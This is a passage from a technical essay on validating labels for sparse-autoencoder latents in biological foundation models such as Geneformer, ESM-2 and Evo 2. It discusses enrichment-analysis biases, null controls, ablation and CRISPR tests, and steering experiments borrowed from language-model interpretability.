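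Applying the same idea to single latents would improve comparisons between models. Schuster paired the latents of multiDGD and Geneformer by the GO terms they share and found an average similarity of 0.16, although all 2,499 terms found for multiDGD also appeared for Geneformer. Her measure counts exact matches, so a latent labeled only "translation" and one labeled only "cytoplasmic translation" are treated as having nothing in common. A measure based on shared information would show how much of the low similarity comes from requiring exact matches.

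Information content could also be used to test Kendiukhov's claim that Geneformer's labels become more abstract in later layers, which is based on reading the labels and counting how many latents have one. If the claim is right, the average information content of the labels, each counted with its ancestors, should fall from the first layer to the twelfth. Scoring labels by information content would also discourage giving every latent a label so broad that it is nearly always true, which is the easiest way to get a high score. A term that covers 90% of its parent's genes adds only 0.15 bits.

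## The pull toward heavily annotated genes

Some genes appear in almost every kind of enrichment result. One reason is that experiments detect changes in some genes more easily than in others, so those genes enter more lists. Another is that some genes have far more annotations, so each one counts toward many terms once it is on a list. Either bias can give a latent a label that is true of its genes but has little to do with what distinguishes the latent from others.

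### Genes that enter lists easily

RNA sequencing counts short stretches of RNA, called reads, and matches each one to a gene. The expected count is roughly the gene's expression multiplied by the length of its transcript, the RNA copy of the gene. Suppose a treatment raises the expression of two genes by half, and one transcript is four times as long as the other. The short gene might go from 40 reads to 60, an increase of two standard errors. The long gene would then go from 160 to 240, an increase of four. A strict test would put only the long gene on the list, although both responded equally.

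This affects GO because genes with the same term often have similar lengths. Young, Wakefield and colleagues (2010), in *Gene ontology analysis for RNA-seq*, examined 7,873 human GO terms and found far more with unusually long or short genes than chance would give. Their method, GOseq, corrects for length in three steps:

1. Find the differentially expressed genes with any standard test.
2. Give each gene a one if it is on the list and a zero if not, and fit a smooth curve that relates the probability of being on the list to transcript length.
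3. Draw many random lists of the same size, using the curve to weight each gene's chance of selection, and count how often they contain at least as many genes with the term as the real list does.

Precise p-values require many random lists (Young and colleagues drew 200,000), so GOseq normally uses the Wallenius distribution instead. This extends the hypergeometric distribution by letting genes with the term have a different chance of selection from other genes. In the earlier example with 8,000 background genes, an overlap of three genes with a 180-gene term had a p-value of 0.0096. If each of those 180 genes is twice as likely as other genes to enter a list, the p-value rises to about 0.055.

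Young and colleagues tried GOseq on prostate cancer cells treated with androgen, a hormone. Eight of the top 25 terms changed. "Membrane" fell from 16th place to 702nd, while "translational elongation", whose genes average only 708 nucleotides, rose from 92nd to 8th. To check which ranking was better, they used existing data on liver and kidney samples measured both by sequencing and with microarrays, which don't have the length bias. GOseq's terms agreed better with the microarray results, but the evidence is modest because the p-value for the improvement was 0.067.

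The same method can correct for the total number of reads, which depends on expression as well as length. This changed more than half of the significant terms in the prostate data. Young and colleagues leave this choice to the user, because high expression may be part of the biology of interest. Length is easier to treat as a nuisance, and *Length Bias Correction in Gene Ontology Enrichment Analysis Using Logistic Regression* (Mi, Di and colleagues, 2012) includes it as an extra variable in a regression. Newer programs also reduce the bias when they estimate expression, according to the review *Functional Enrichment Analysis of Regulatory Elements*.

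### One ranking that predicts most functions

Biologists call a gene multifunctional if it has many functions. Gillis and Pavlidis (2011), in *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis*, measure this with a weighted count of the gene's GO terms:

$$M_g=\sum_{i\,:\,g\in i}\frac{1}{n_i\,(N-n_i)}$$

The sum runs over the terms that gene $g$ carries, $n_i$ is the number of genes with term $i$, and $N$ is the total number of genes. The fewer genes a term has, the more it adds to the score, unless it covers more than half of all genes.

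The weights come from asking which single ranking of all genes best predicts the members of every term, as scored by AUROC (the chance that a member ranks above a non-member). If two neighbors in the ranking, $a$ and $b$, swap places so that $b$ is now higher, the AUROC for term $i$ rises by $1/(n_i(N-n_i))$ if the term contains $b$ but not $a$, and falls by that amount if it contains $a$ but not $b$. These changes sum to $M_b-M_a$ over all terms, so the best single ranking orders genes from highest $M$ to lowest.

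Gillis and Pavlidis tested this ranking on 10,127 GO terms with 20 to 1,000 genes each and got an average AUROC of 0.90. The ranking is the same for DNA repair as for digestion, so it contains no information about any particular function. They point out that it is circular, because they built it from the annotations that it predicts. However, it also predicted disease genes, with an average AUROC of 0.76 across 4,069 sets from OMIM, a catalog of genetic disorders. For Alzheimer's disease the AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.74 for a machine-learning method that used protein interactions. This could mean that multifunctional genes contribute to more diseases, or that researchers annotate a gene more thoroughly once they have linked it to a disease.

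The highest-ranked human genes include TNF and TGFB1, two heavily studied signaling genes. Gillis and Pavlidis leave open whether such genes do more than others or only appear to.

They also showed how this can make a method look better at finding specific functions than it is. "Guilt by association" predicts a gene's function from its neighbors in a network, such as a network of interacting proteins. On one such network, a standard program reached an average AUROC of 0.70, but ranking genes by their number of neighbors, regardless of which genes those were, reached 0.63. For a fairer test, they generated 1,000 random networks in which every gene kept its number of neighbors. One GO term with an AUROC of 0.67 clearly beat these networks (p < 0.001), while another with an AUROC of 0.78 did so only narrowly (p ≈ 0.035), so the higher score was weaker evidence that the specific connections mattered.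 *Progress and challenges in the computational prediction of gene function using networks* (Pavlidis, Gillis and colleagues, 2012) describes predictions that favor well-annotated genes as usually correct but generic.

### What heavy annotation does to an enrichment test

Unequal annotation doesn't invalidate ORA unless the process that selects the genes also favors heavily annotated ones. If every background gene is equally likely to enter the list, heavily annotated genes will appear in it no more often than chance predicts.

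The table shows how large the effect can be for a list of 20 genes that have no real connection to any term. It assumes 8,000 background genes, 5,000 independent terms of 180 genes each, and the same number of annotations for every listed gene.

| Annotations per listed gene, relative to the background | Expected overlap with a term | Terms with p < 0.01 | Chance of any label after BH |
|---|---|---|---|
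| Same | 0.45 | 48 | 2% |
| 1.5 times | 0.68 | About 140 | 18% |
| Twice | 0.90 | About 290 | 83% |

The correction for multiple testing assumes that the p-values are right, so it works in the first row but fails in the last. Real lists could easily reach the last row. Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology*, found that 16% of human genes have 58% of the annotations. Each of these genes has, on average, about seven times as many annotations as one of the other genes. A random list of 20 genes would include about three from this group, and a list with ten would have twice the average number of annotations per gene.

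To tell whether a label depends on such genes, a researcher can judge the enrichment result by its robustness and uniqueness, as Ballouz, Pavlidis and Gillis (2016) propose in *Using predictive specificity to determine when gene set analysis is biologically meaningful*. Both can be assessed even when nobody knows the correct answer. A robust result survives small changes to the gene list. The overlap of three genes in the earlier example is fragile, since removing one of them raises the p-value about sevenfold. A unique result appears for this list but not for most others. The most frequent label in Schuster's analysis of multiDGD is far from unique, since more than half of the labeled latents received it.

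Both ideas apply to Kendiukhov's atlas. In the first layer of Geneformer, latent 2829 is labeled "MAPK/TGFβ signaling" and has matches in all five databases. Its top genes include TGFB1, one of the most multifunctional genes in Gillis and Pavlidis's ranking. The label may well be correct, but a reader should ask whether the latent would still get it without TGFB1, and how many other latents with TGFB1 among their top genes have a similar label.

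### Labels that change with the GO release

Because GO changes, the same gene list can get different labels in different years. Tomczak and colleagues tested gene lists from 104 disease analyses against GO versions spanning a decade, and the results from early and recent versions had little in common. *Evaluating the effects of testing framework and annotation updates* (Guo, 2017) reanalyzed two published studies, on breast cancer and multiple sclerosis, and in most cases got results that differed from or added to the original ones. Guo also varied the statistical test, so changes in GO may not account for all the differences.

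Some of this change is progress, because a term can become significant when curators add missing annotations. But curators also restructure the hierarchy and revise old records, as *Understanding how and why the Gene Ontology and its annotations evolve* (Huntley, Sawford and colleagues, 2014) explains. Kendiukhov doesn't specify in the methods which GO release the atlas used. Rerunning the tests with an older and a newer release would show which labels depend on that choice. Labels that change would not necessarily be wrong, but they would be weak evidence about the model, which doesn't change between releases.

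### Do latents favor highly expressed genes?

A latent's gene list doesn't come from a test on read counts, so GOseq's length correction doesn't apply directly. The equivalent question is whether a gene's expression affects its chance of being among a latent's top 20 genes. This could depend on how one computes the mean activation, which Kendiukhov doesn't describe in detail.

Suppose gene A occurs in all 2,000 sampled cells, and the latent's activation on it is always 1. Gene B occurs in only ten cells, and the latent's activation on it is always 5. If the mean covers only the cells in which a gene occurs, B ranks first, with a mean of 5 against 1. If a missing gene counts as zero, A ranks first, with a mean of 1 against 0.025. The first method lets a rare gene reach the top because of a few unusual cells, while the second favors genes that are expressed everywhere.

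*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a study of language models, reports both kinds of problem in choosing latents to examine. Ranking latents by how often they were active selected ones that were almost always on, and the top word for every one of them was "the". The twelve latents first chosen as "most selective" had top words that occurred only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text, too few for an experiment.

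No published study of latents appears to have tested whether expression or annotation count explains its enrichment labels. Kendiukhov describes no such control. The closest work may be *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026), which compares gene signatures with latents from models of tissue images. It defines a base frequency for each gene, which could be a starting point for such a control. It also groups each model's latents into the same number of clusters, because a model with more latents has more chances to match a signature.

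### A check with matched lists

The check follows the same plan as the one with co-expression-matched lists, but matches the lists on expression and annotation count. It has five steps:

1. For every gene in the sampled cells, record how many cells it occurs in, its average expression, and how many terms it carries in the databases used, including inherited ones.
2. Compute the average of each quantity for every latent's top 20 genes, and compare it with the average over the background.
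3. Sort the background genes into groups with similar expression and annotation counts. With ten levels of each, 8,000 genes would form up to 100 groups.
4. For each latent, build 1,000 random lists by replacing every gene with a random one from the same group.
5. Run the same test and correction on the random lists, and report the share of the latents' labels that beat at least 95% of them.

The closer the share of random lists that receive any label is to the share of real latents that do, the more of the latents' labels could come from expression and annotation count alone.

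The third step could cause the check to reject a correct "ribosome" label. Ribosomal genes are highly expressed, and if they also have similar annotation counts, many will fall into the same few groups, so a random replacement for one would often be another. Broader groups reduce this problem but match genes less closely, so it would be sensible to report results for both narrow and broad groups.

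The enrichment method PADOG gives less weight to genes that belong to many sets, and its developers found that this improved the results. Simillion and colleagues object that such genes are likely to be key regulators, which a biologist would not want to lose. The matched check avoids part of this objection because it keeps every gene on the latent's list at full weight and changes only the baseline the list is compared with.

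A variant would avoid annotation counts. Each layer of Geneformer has about 4,600 latents with 20 genes each, or about 92,000 places in all. If 8,000 genes are candidates for these places, each gene appears on 11.5 lists on average, which is enough to measure directly how easily each gene enters a list. One could then draw random lists in which each gene appears as often as it does in the real ones, much as Gillis and Pavlidis preserved each gene's number of neighbors.

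### Does the U-shaped profile show abstraction?

Kendiukhov uses the annotation rate to infer how Geneformer processes biology. The rate is 57–59% in layers 0 and 1, falls to 45.4% at layer 8, and rises to about 56% at layers 10 and 11. It then falls again, except for a brief rise at layer 16. He interprets layers 0–4 as molecular machinery that fits existing terms, layers 5–9 as "abstract computation" that is hard to match to a single term, and layers 10–12 as a return to more specialized biology.

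The dip is too large to be sampling noise. With about 4,600 latents per layer, the standard error of each rate is about 0.7 percentage points if the latents are independent. But the rate doesn't measure how abstract a layer's latents are, because GO has terms for broad processes too, and an abstract latent could get a broad label instead of none. The labels at layer 11 describe broad programs such as cell differentiation, yet that layer has nearly as many labeled latents as the early layers.

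The rival explanation is that the top genes in the middle layers have fewer annotations. The number of significant matches in each database gives some evidence about whether this is true.

| Database | Layer 0 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 | Fall from layer 0 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GO biological process | 10,153 | 6,850 | 8,785 | 33% |
| Reactome | 11,001 | 7,169 | 8,957 | 35% |
| KEGG | 2,650 | 1,570 | 2,089 | 41% |
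| STRING | 302 | 199 | 227 | 34% |
| TRRUST (targets of a transcription factor) | 155 | 90 | 112 | 42% |

All five fall by a third or more and then partly recover. GO and STRING lose almost the same share of their matches. If the middle layers had shifted toward abstract biology, one might expect GO, which covers broad processes, to lose far fewer than STRING, which records associations between particular proteins. A drop in the number of well-annotated genes would affect all the databases at once, because a well-studied gene tends to be in all of them. A third possibility, that latents in the middle layers group genes that are less closely related, would also affect them all.

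Three measurements could separate the first two explanations.

| Measurement for each layer | If the biology becomes more abstract | If annotation density varies |
|---|---|---|
| Average annotation count of top genes | Roughly constant | Lowest near layer 8 |
| Share of matched random lists with a label | Roughly constant | Follows the same U shape |
| Breadth of the terms that latents match | Greatest in the middle layers | No particular pattern |

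A regression like the one Mi and colleagues use for transcript length could combine them. It would predict whether a latent has a label from its layer and from the average annotation count and expression of its top genes. If the differences between layers disappeared once the other variables were included, the U shape would reflect how heavily those genes are annotated and would not be evidence of abstraction. A model whose middle layers concentrate on poorly studied genes would still be worth investigating.

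The comparison with scGPT is not very informative. Kendiukhov describes scGPT's profile as weaker but similar, with rates between 28.7% and 33.9%. The largest jump between neighboring layers, from 28.9% to 33.9%, covers nearly the whole range. With about 2,000 latents per layer, the standard error is about one percentage point, so some of the variation is probably noise.

### Labels computed from protein shape

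One way to avoid the problem of unequal annotation is to use labels that a program can compute for every protein. In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) trained autoencoders with 10,240 latents on three layers of the smallest version of ESM-2 and labeled the latents by the computed local shape of the protein where they are active.

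For each latent, they took up to 500 proteins on which it was most active and looked up their structures in a database of predictions by AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. They described the 21-residue window around each residue with 44 numbers. Most of these measure shape, such as how sharply the chain bends and how many other residues are close by, and some record the mix of amino acids. They then trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the latent is active at the residue.

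They scored the classifier by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing would score around 0.01 here, roughly the share of residues that are active. To test significance, they shuffled the active residues within each protein 100 times and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The table compares the results with those for InterPro labels on individual residues.

| Layer | Significant geometric label | Of these, PR-AUC above 0.3 | Significant InterPro label |
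|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.4% | 4.9% | 42.0% |
| 4 | 92.8% | 18.3% | 61.5% |
| 6 | 94.5% | 8.1% | 67.7% |

Nearly every latent has a significant geometric label, but few of these labels predict well. Only about 4%, 17% and 8% of all latents in the three layers pass both tests. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge this gap and concentrate on labels with a PR-AUC above 0.3. The null is also fairly easy to beat. Active residues often sit next to each other, and neighboring residues tend to have similar surroundings, but shuffling scatters the active ones along the protein. Moving each active stretch as a block to a random position would be a stricter test.

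These labels partly escape the pull toward well-studied proteins. Every residue in a predicted structure has a measurable shape, so a latent can get a label even if no curator has looked at its proteins. But the proteins came from Swiss-Prot, so experts had already reviewed their entries. Setlur and colleagues limited the influence of large families by grouping sequences with at least 30% identity and drawing at most one protein from each group.

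AlphaFold has its own bias, because it predicts best when a protein has many known relatives. Its predictions for Swiss-Prot proteins are mostly confident, with a median score of 91 out of 100, but they are less reliable for unfamiliar proteins. Setlur and colleagues also acknowledge that agreement between AlphaFold and ESM-2 may be partly circular, because both models learn from natural protein sequences and may have picked up the same patterns. The researchers checked a small number of cases against experimentally determined structures.

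In their most direct test, they applied the classifiers trained on Swiss-Prot, unchanged, to 50,000 protein families that were not used in training. These families came from the DNA of microbial communities, and most had no database annotations. The median PR-AUC exceeded 0.5 for 169 latents in layer 2, 376 in layer 4 and 420 in layer 6, out of 10,240 in each. Latent 8518, for example, marks a twisted pair of beta strands joined by a turn. It scored 0.62 on Swiss-Prot and an average of 0.73 on six of the new families. For these few hundred latents, the label still holds on proteins where curated annotations could not have produced the match.

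However, a biologist who knows that a latent marks a twisted beta sheet still doesn't know what the protein does. Single-cell models have no obvious equivalent to these structural labels. The closest would be to label a latent with a group of genes whose expression rises and falls together in an independent dataset. Such groups can include genes that nobody has studied, but someone would still have to work out what the genes do.

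## Whether a sound label says what the latent does

A label can still be only a hypothesis about what the latent does in the model, even if it was tested against the right background, remains significant after correction for many tests, and scores better than matched random lists. Bora and colleagues describe the same limit for gene lists, concluding that enrichment analysis is good at generating hypotheses but needs separate validation before it can support firm conclusions. For a gene list, validation usually means another experiment on cells. For a latent, a researcher can also test the label without a laboratory, by changing the latent and measuring how the model's predictions respond.

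### Switching off 50 labeled latents

Kendiukhov picked 50 latents with many annotations from layer 11 of Geneformer and tested each on 200 cells:

1. Run the cell through the model up to layer 11 and encode the activations with the autoencoder.
2. Set the chosen latent to zero, decode, and put the result in place of the original activations.
3. Let layers 12 to 17 run, and record how the output logits change at each gene. Logits are the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities.
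4. Divide the average change at genes that carry the latent's label by the average change at all other genes, ignoring signs.

$$\text{specificity}=\frac{|\bar\Delta_{\text{labeled}}|}{|\bar\Delta_{\text{other}}|}$$

If the label were unrelated to where the effect falls, the ratio would be about 1. The median was 2.36, with 30 of the 50 latents above 2 and six above 10. On average, the logits changed by −0.116 at labeled genes and −0.005 elsewhere. A drop of 0.116 lowers the odds of a prediction by about 11%, so the typical effect was modest.

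The ratio hides a good deal, as four of the ten highest-scoring latents show.

| Latent | Label | Change at labeled genes | Change at other genes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | Cell differentiation (negative regulation) | −0.208 | +0.002 | 114.5 |
| 3692 | Degradation of faulty proteins (ERAD) | −0.129 | −0.001 | 108.1 |
| 4516 | Mitotic spindle microtubules | +0.672 | +0.063 | 10.6 |
| 1023 | Mitotic spindle microtubules | −2.799 | −0.367 | 7.6 |

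The two highest ratios are high because their denominators are close to zero. Latent 1023 has more than 13 times the effect of latent 2035 on its labeled genes but a far lower ratio. Removing one of the two spindle latents lowers the logits at spindle genes, while removing the other raises them. The ratio ignores signs, so both count as confirmation of the same label.

### The missing control

Kendiukhov's paper reports no control with randomly chosen gene sets or other latents, which matters because enrichment alone can produce a high ratio. Suppose a latent is active at 20 of 8,000 genes, and three of those 20 carry a term that covers 180 genes. Suppose also that removing the latent changes the logit by the same amount $d$ at each of the 20 genes and has no effect elsewhere. The average change is then $3d/180$ at labeled genes and $17d/7820$ at the others, a ratio of 7.7. Removing the latent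 has the same effect at every gene where it is active, labeled or not, so the ratio only measures the enrichment a second time.

The same holds for latents that are active at more genes. If a latent is active at 1,000 genes and 45 of them carry the term, twice what chance predicts, the ratio is 2.05. The median of 2.36 is therefore about what one would expect from latents somewhat more than twice as active on their labeled genes as on others. The experiment shows that later layers respond when these latents are removed, which activation data alone could not show, but it doesn't show that the response is related to the function in the label.

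Random gene sets would be a weak control because they would rarely contain the latent's top genes, so their ratios would stay near 1. It would be more informative to leave out the 20 genes that produced the label and check whether removing the latent still affects the remaining genes with the term more than the rest. It would also be more informative to compare labeled and unlabeled genes at which the latent is equally active. If removing the latent affects the labeled genes more, the model is using it in a way that depends on the function.

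The same experiment on layer 7 of scGPT gave a median ratio of 0.98, and none of the 50 latents exceeded 2. Kendiukhov attributes this to the inputs. scGPT takes each gene's expression level as input, but he had not kept those values, so he set them all to 1.0. This is plausible, since a latent can't affect its usual genes if these inputs leave it inactive there. Reconstruction error could also be responsible, because step 2 replaces the activations with the autoencoder's imperfect copy. Unless the comparison run did the same, the error would disturb every gene and pull the ratio toward 1. Repeating the experiment with real expression values would show whether scGPT's labels do any better.

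### Knocking down genes in cells

Researchers can also intervene on the cells before the model sees them. Kendiukhov used data on K562 cells in which researchers had suppressed one gene at a time with CRISPR interference. He chose 100 suppressed genes, of which 48 were transcription factors with known targets in TRRUST. For each, he looked for latents in layer 11 of Geneformer whose activation changed, and tested whether their top genes were enriched for the factor's targets. If the model represents which factor regulates which genes, suppressing a factor should change the activation of the latents that represent its targets.

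Suppressing a gene changed at least one latent in 92 of 100 cases, with an average of 2.54 latents changed. But only 3 of the 48 transcription factors (6.2%) produced a response that matched their known targets, below Kendiukhov's 30% criterion for success.

The failure might have occurred because the autoencoder was trained only on K562 cells, so he trained new ones on an equal mix of positions from K562 cells and from immune, kidney and lung cells. At layer 11, 5 of the 48 factors now matched, but none of the three that had matched before was among them. There were no matches at layer 0, four at layer 5 and one at layer 17. He concludes that the limitation is in Geneformer itself.

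Chance could explain both counts. If each factor had a 5% chance of matching by luck, 48 factors would give 2.4 matches on average, with three or more 43% of the time and five or more 9% of the time. The rise from three to five is therefore not evidence of improvement. The lack of overlap between the two groups also suggests chance.

The test had little power, so this result doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. A factor passes only if one of the two or three responding latents has the factor's targets among its top 20 genes. Layer 11 has only 112 significant matches between a latent and any factor's set of targets, across 4,598 latents. A factor without such a latent could hardly pass, whatever the model has learned. TRRUST also records only a fraction of real regulatory relationships, as Kendiukhov acknowledges. Retraining the autoencoder on other tissues doesn't change the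 database, the test or the suppressed cells.

The result also has limited bearing on most labels in the atlas, because a label like "DNA repair" doesn't specify which factor controls the repair genes. A more direct test would suppress a repair gene and check whether the latents labeled "DNA repair" respond more than others. The data include 52 suppressed genes that were not among the 48 factors, but the paper reports the matching only for transcription factors.

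### A prophage latent on new genomes

A label that describes what a latent responds to can be tested without any intervention, by running the latent on new data. Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA from many kinds of organism, and its developers reported that latent 19746 tracks prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into bacterial chromosomes. In *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) ran this latent on 80 bacterial genomes from 47 species, in which experts had marked 386 prophages.

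The label held unevenly. In some genomes the latent was active in the prophages and quiet elsewhere. In others it had a noisy baseline, or was active at scattered places outside any prophage. To score it, Lindsey and colleagues smoothed the signal, merged nearby regions, and computed the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four outcomes of a classification:

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

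It is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0 for one that guesses. Unlike F1, it takes the true negatives into account.

| Method | Average MCC |
|---|---|
| geNomad, which combines sequence similarity with a neural network | 0.794 |
| PHASTER, which compares sequences with known phages | 0.786 |
| Classifier trained on Evo 2's activations | 0.680 |
| Evo 2 latent 19746 | 0.636 |

The latent did almost as well as the classifier, which is impressive because the classifier learned from labeled examples and the autoencoder did not. But much of the latent's score may come from the processing, which raised the classifier's MCC from 0.439 to 0.680, partly by adjusting for each genome's baseline. A researcher who read the latent's raw activation as "prophage" would probably do considerably worse than 0.636. Both scores could also be a little high if Lindsey and colleagues tuned the processing on the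 genomes they used for scoring.

But some apparent false positives were probably real phages. A total of 305 regions outside the marked prophages were flagged by at least two of the models tested. Manual review found 22 likely phages and 92 possible ones among them. The reference annotations are therefore incomplete, as Swiss-Prot's were for the Nudix latent.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the unevenness may arise because Evo 2 was trained on too little DNA from some groups of bacteria, or because it spreads the prophage signal over several internal components, including this latent. In the second case, "prophage" would correctly label part of a representation but be misleading as a label for the whole. Distinguishing these explanations would require searching for other latents that are active in the genomes where this one fails.

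### How often an enriched label predicts an effect

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tested the link between labels and effects more systematically, using four autoencoders on two small Pythia language models. Each latent's label was the token, or word fragment, with the highest enrichment, meaning how often it came next when the latent was active relative to how common it was overall. A label counted if its enrichment exceeded 4. As a null check, the paper also scored 16 artificial candidates, such as random directions. None exceeded 1.2, so the test was sound by the usual standard.

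They then took the 150 most enriched latents from each autoencoder and removed each one's contribution on text they had not used for labeling. A label passed if removing the latent hurt predictions of its token more than other predictions:

$$S=\frac{\Delta L_{\text{token}}-\Delta L_{\text{other}}}{\mathrm{SE}}>1.96$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the rise in prediction error and SE is the standard error of the difference. The loss for the token itself also had to rise, which excluded effects in the wrong direction that Kendiukhov's ratio would count. An earlier version of the study also used a ratio, and one latent scored 1,644 because its denominator was close to zero.

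Of the 600 latents, 405 could be judged. Ablation supported the labels of 45% of these, compared with 0.5% for control latents that were about as active but had other labels. Enrichment is therefore a useful guide to a latent's effect, though more than half of the labels that passed it failed the ablation test. The controls were probably unlikely to pass, since a latent with another label is seldom active just before the token in question, but they do show that latents rarely pass the test by accident.

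Some labels failed because of the test's limits. To measure its sensitivity, the researchers removed directions chosen to influence the token as directly as possible. The test detected 90% of these in the smaller model but 7% in one layer of the larger model, where removing the direction usually had the wrong effect. In the smaller model alone, 40% of labels passed the removal test. Adding each latent where it was inactive supported 65% of labels, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. The researchers warn that failing one kind of intervention doesn't prove a latent irrelevant, even for the 30% that passed neither.

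Of the 191 latents that lacked enough test data, 118 were labeled "send", from the name Townsend, which occurred 140 times in the text used for labeling, all within one article. The enrichment was real in that text but depended on a single source, much as a single-cell label can depend on one donor.

### Why activations alone can't fix the effect

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why more data wouldn't prevent such failures. The two replication latents imagined earlier are active on the same genes, but later layers use only one of them. Observing additional ordinary inputs can't show which one, because the two are always active together.

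Their general result is that natural inputs show how the output varies only along the directions in which activations actually vary. If an intervention moves the activations in a direction outside that range, the observations are compatible with an effect of any size or sign. A model whose weights are available offers a way out, since one can compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes for a small move in any direction. The expected effect of an edit is then approximately

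$$\alpha=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\Delta(\mathbf{h})^{\top}\,\nabla F(\mathbf{h})\bigr]$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation vector, $\Delta(\mathbf{h})$ the change the intervention makes to it, $F$ the output, and the average runs over inputs. This costs one backward pass through the model per input. Guo and colleagues call it attribution. It runs from the latent to the output, whereas the attribution of Claye and colleagues runs from the input genes to the latent.

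The experiments covered four language models and eleven tasks, such as naming a country's capital. For latents that a standard discovery method selected, the attribution was typically 3% to 5% as large as the effect implied by a regression of the output on the latent's activation. When the researchers switched off single latents, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases with a nonzero effect, compared with 17% to 35% for the regression. The regression did worse than guessing partly because it used only the last position in the text, so it predicted no change for latents active elsewhere, which counted as wrong.

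In one example, a model completing a sentence about Turkey gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the top-ranked latent barely changed this, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the overall results, so it illustrates the gap between a latent's rank and its effect but doesn't measure it. The gradient approximation also failed for most latents when they steered a latent to five times its highest observed activation.

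### Labels that hold at one dose

An intervention can itself give a partial answer if a researcher tries only one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied chat models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Steering adds a multiple of a latent's direction to the activations. In Qwen3-1.7B, one latent was most active in passages where the model says that, as an AI, it has no feelings, so they labeled it "AI self-disclaimer". They then asked the model questions about its identity, 96 times at each strength:

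| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Raising the latent removed the disclaimers, which should not have happened if it simply produced them. At +500, the model wrote about contemplation and introspection instead. The researchers conclude that the label describes the latent's "activation regime", the range in which it normally operates, rather than what the direction causes in general.

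The evidence for Qwen is messy because only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were free of heavy repetition. The evidence is clearer for a latent in Gemma-2-2B with a similar label. Steering it at a strength of −200 reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97% to 61% and raised the share speaking as a collective "we" from 6% to 100%. Almost 90% of the answers at that strength were fluent. A screen of Qwen's 50 top-ranked latents found no further clean case, but steering strong enough to change the style mostly ruined the text, so the screen can't show how common such latents are.

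A defender of the original label could object that these strengths are unnatural. A push of 500 is about a third of the average length of Qwen's activation vectors, and a negative push can take a latent below zero, which never happens in normal use. This is a fair defense of the label as a description of ordinary inputs, but it is less help to someone who wants to use the latent to control the model.

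Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also steered three latents at once. Suppressing any one of them at −500 left unrelated tasks intact, but suppressing all three turned a soup recipe into a template filled with meaningless codes. Such codes appeared in 7 of 72 answers with all three suppressed, 6 of 2,400 with random directions that disturbed the activations by the same amount, and none of 360 with five other sets of three latents. The other sets caused more repetitive text, so the original three differ in the kind of damage they cause. Random directions also made the text noticeably less varied, so comparing steered text only with unsteered text would overstate how much of the change is specific to a latent.

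### What carries over to biological models

Guo and colleagues' argument applies to biological models as well as language models. Enrichment p-values and F1 scores come from activations and annotations, so we can't learn from them what happens when someone changes a latent. A co-expression-matched null or a control with shuffled weights strengthens the evidence for a label, but both still compare activations. Biology may be a harder case than text because so many genes rise and fall together. The gradient should be as easy to compute in Geneformer or ESM-2 as in a language model, and it would give an estimate for every labeled latent in a layer instead of 50.

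The 45% figure from Pythia doesn't carry over to gene sets or protein labels, because each Pythia label named one token, which made it obvious which prediction to watch. This is less obvious for a gene set, and least obvious for a protein label such as "binding site". These studies don't show whether the share of supported labels would be higher or lower there. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* intervened on ESM-2 to test proposed mappings between versions of different sizes. It altered one position in one version, carried the change across with the mapping, and checked whether predictions of hidden residues shifted in the same way. This distinguished real mappings from all the false ones, so interventions of this kind can work in a protein model, but the experiment involved no latents.

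The steering results suggest checks that biologists could borrow. Schuster raised latent 2306 to its maximum, and raising it by a series of smaller amounts would show whether the gas transport terms appear throughout the range or only at the top. Testing latents together matters even more in biology, because so many share a label. Removing all latents with the same label at once, and comparing the result with an equally large disturbance in random directions, would test the label better than removing them one by one.

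### A label for what the latent responds to

People who use labels as an index can reply that this doesn't affect their use, because "DNA repair" may mean only that the latent is active at repair genes, with no claim about its effect. The language-model studies partly support this view. Guo and colleagues say that discovery scores remain useful for finding candidates, and enriched latents in Pythia were far more likely than the controls to have the expected effect.

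The reply is sound as long as the label only describes inputs, but that description can still be wrong. The prophage latent failed in some genomes, for example, and that failure has nothing to do with the latent's effect. The wording also tends to shift from describing inputs to describing the model. Kendiukhov moves from labels to the claim that the models "have internalized organized biological knowledge", which a description of inputs can't establish on its own.

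One way to prevent the drift is to give each latent two labels. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite work on language models that describes latents by their effect on the output. They also cite a finding that latents which score well as descriptions of inputs rarely score well on their effects. In Geneformer, the first label could be based on the genes where a latent is active, and the second on the genes whose predictions change most when the latent is removed. The two spindle latents in layer 11 would then share the first label, but their second labels would differ, because one latent raises the model's predictions for spindle genes and the other lowers them.
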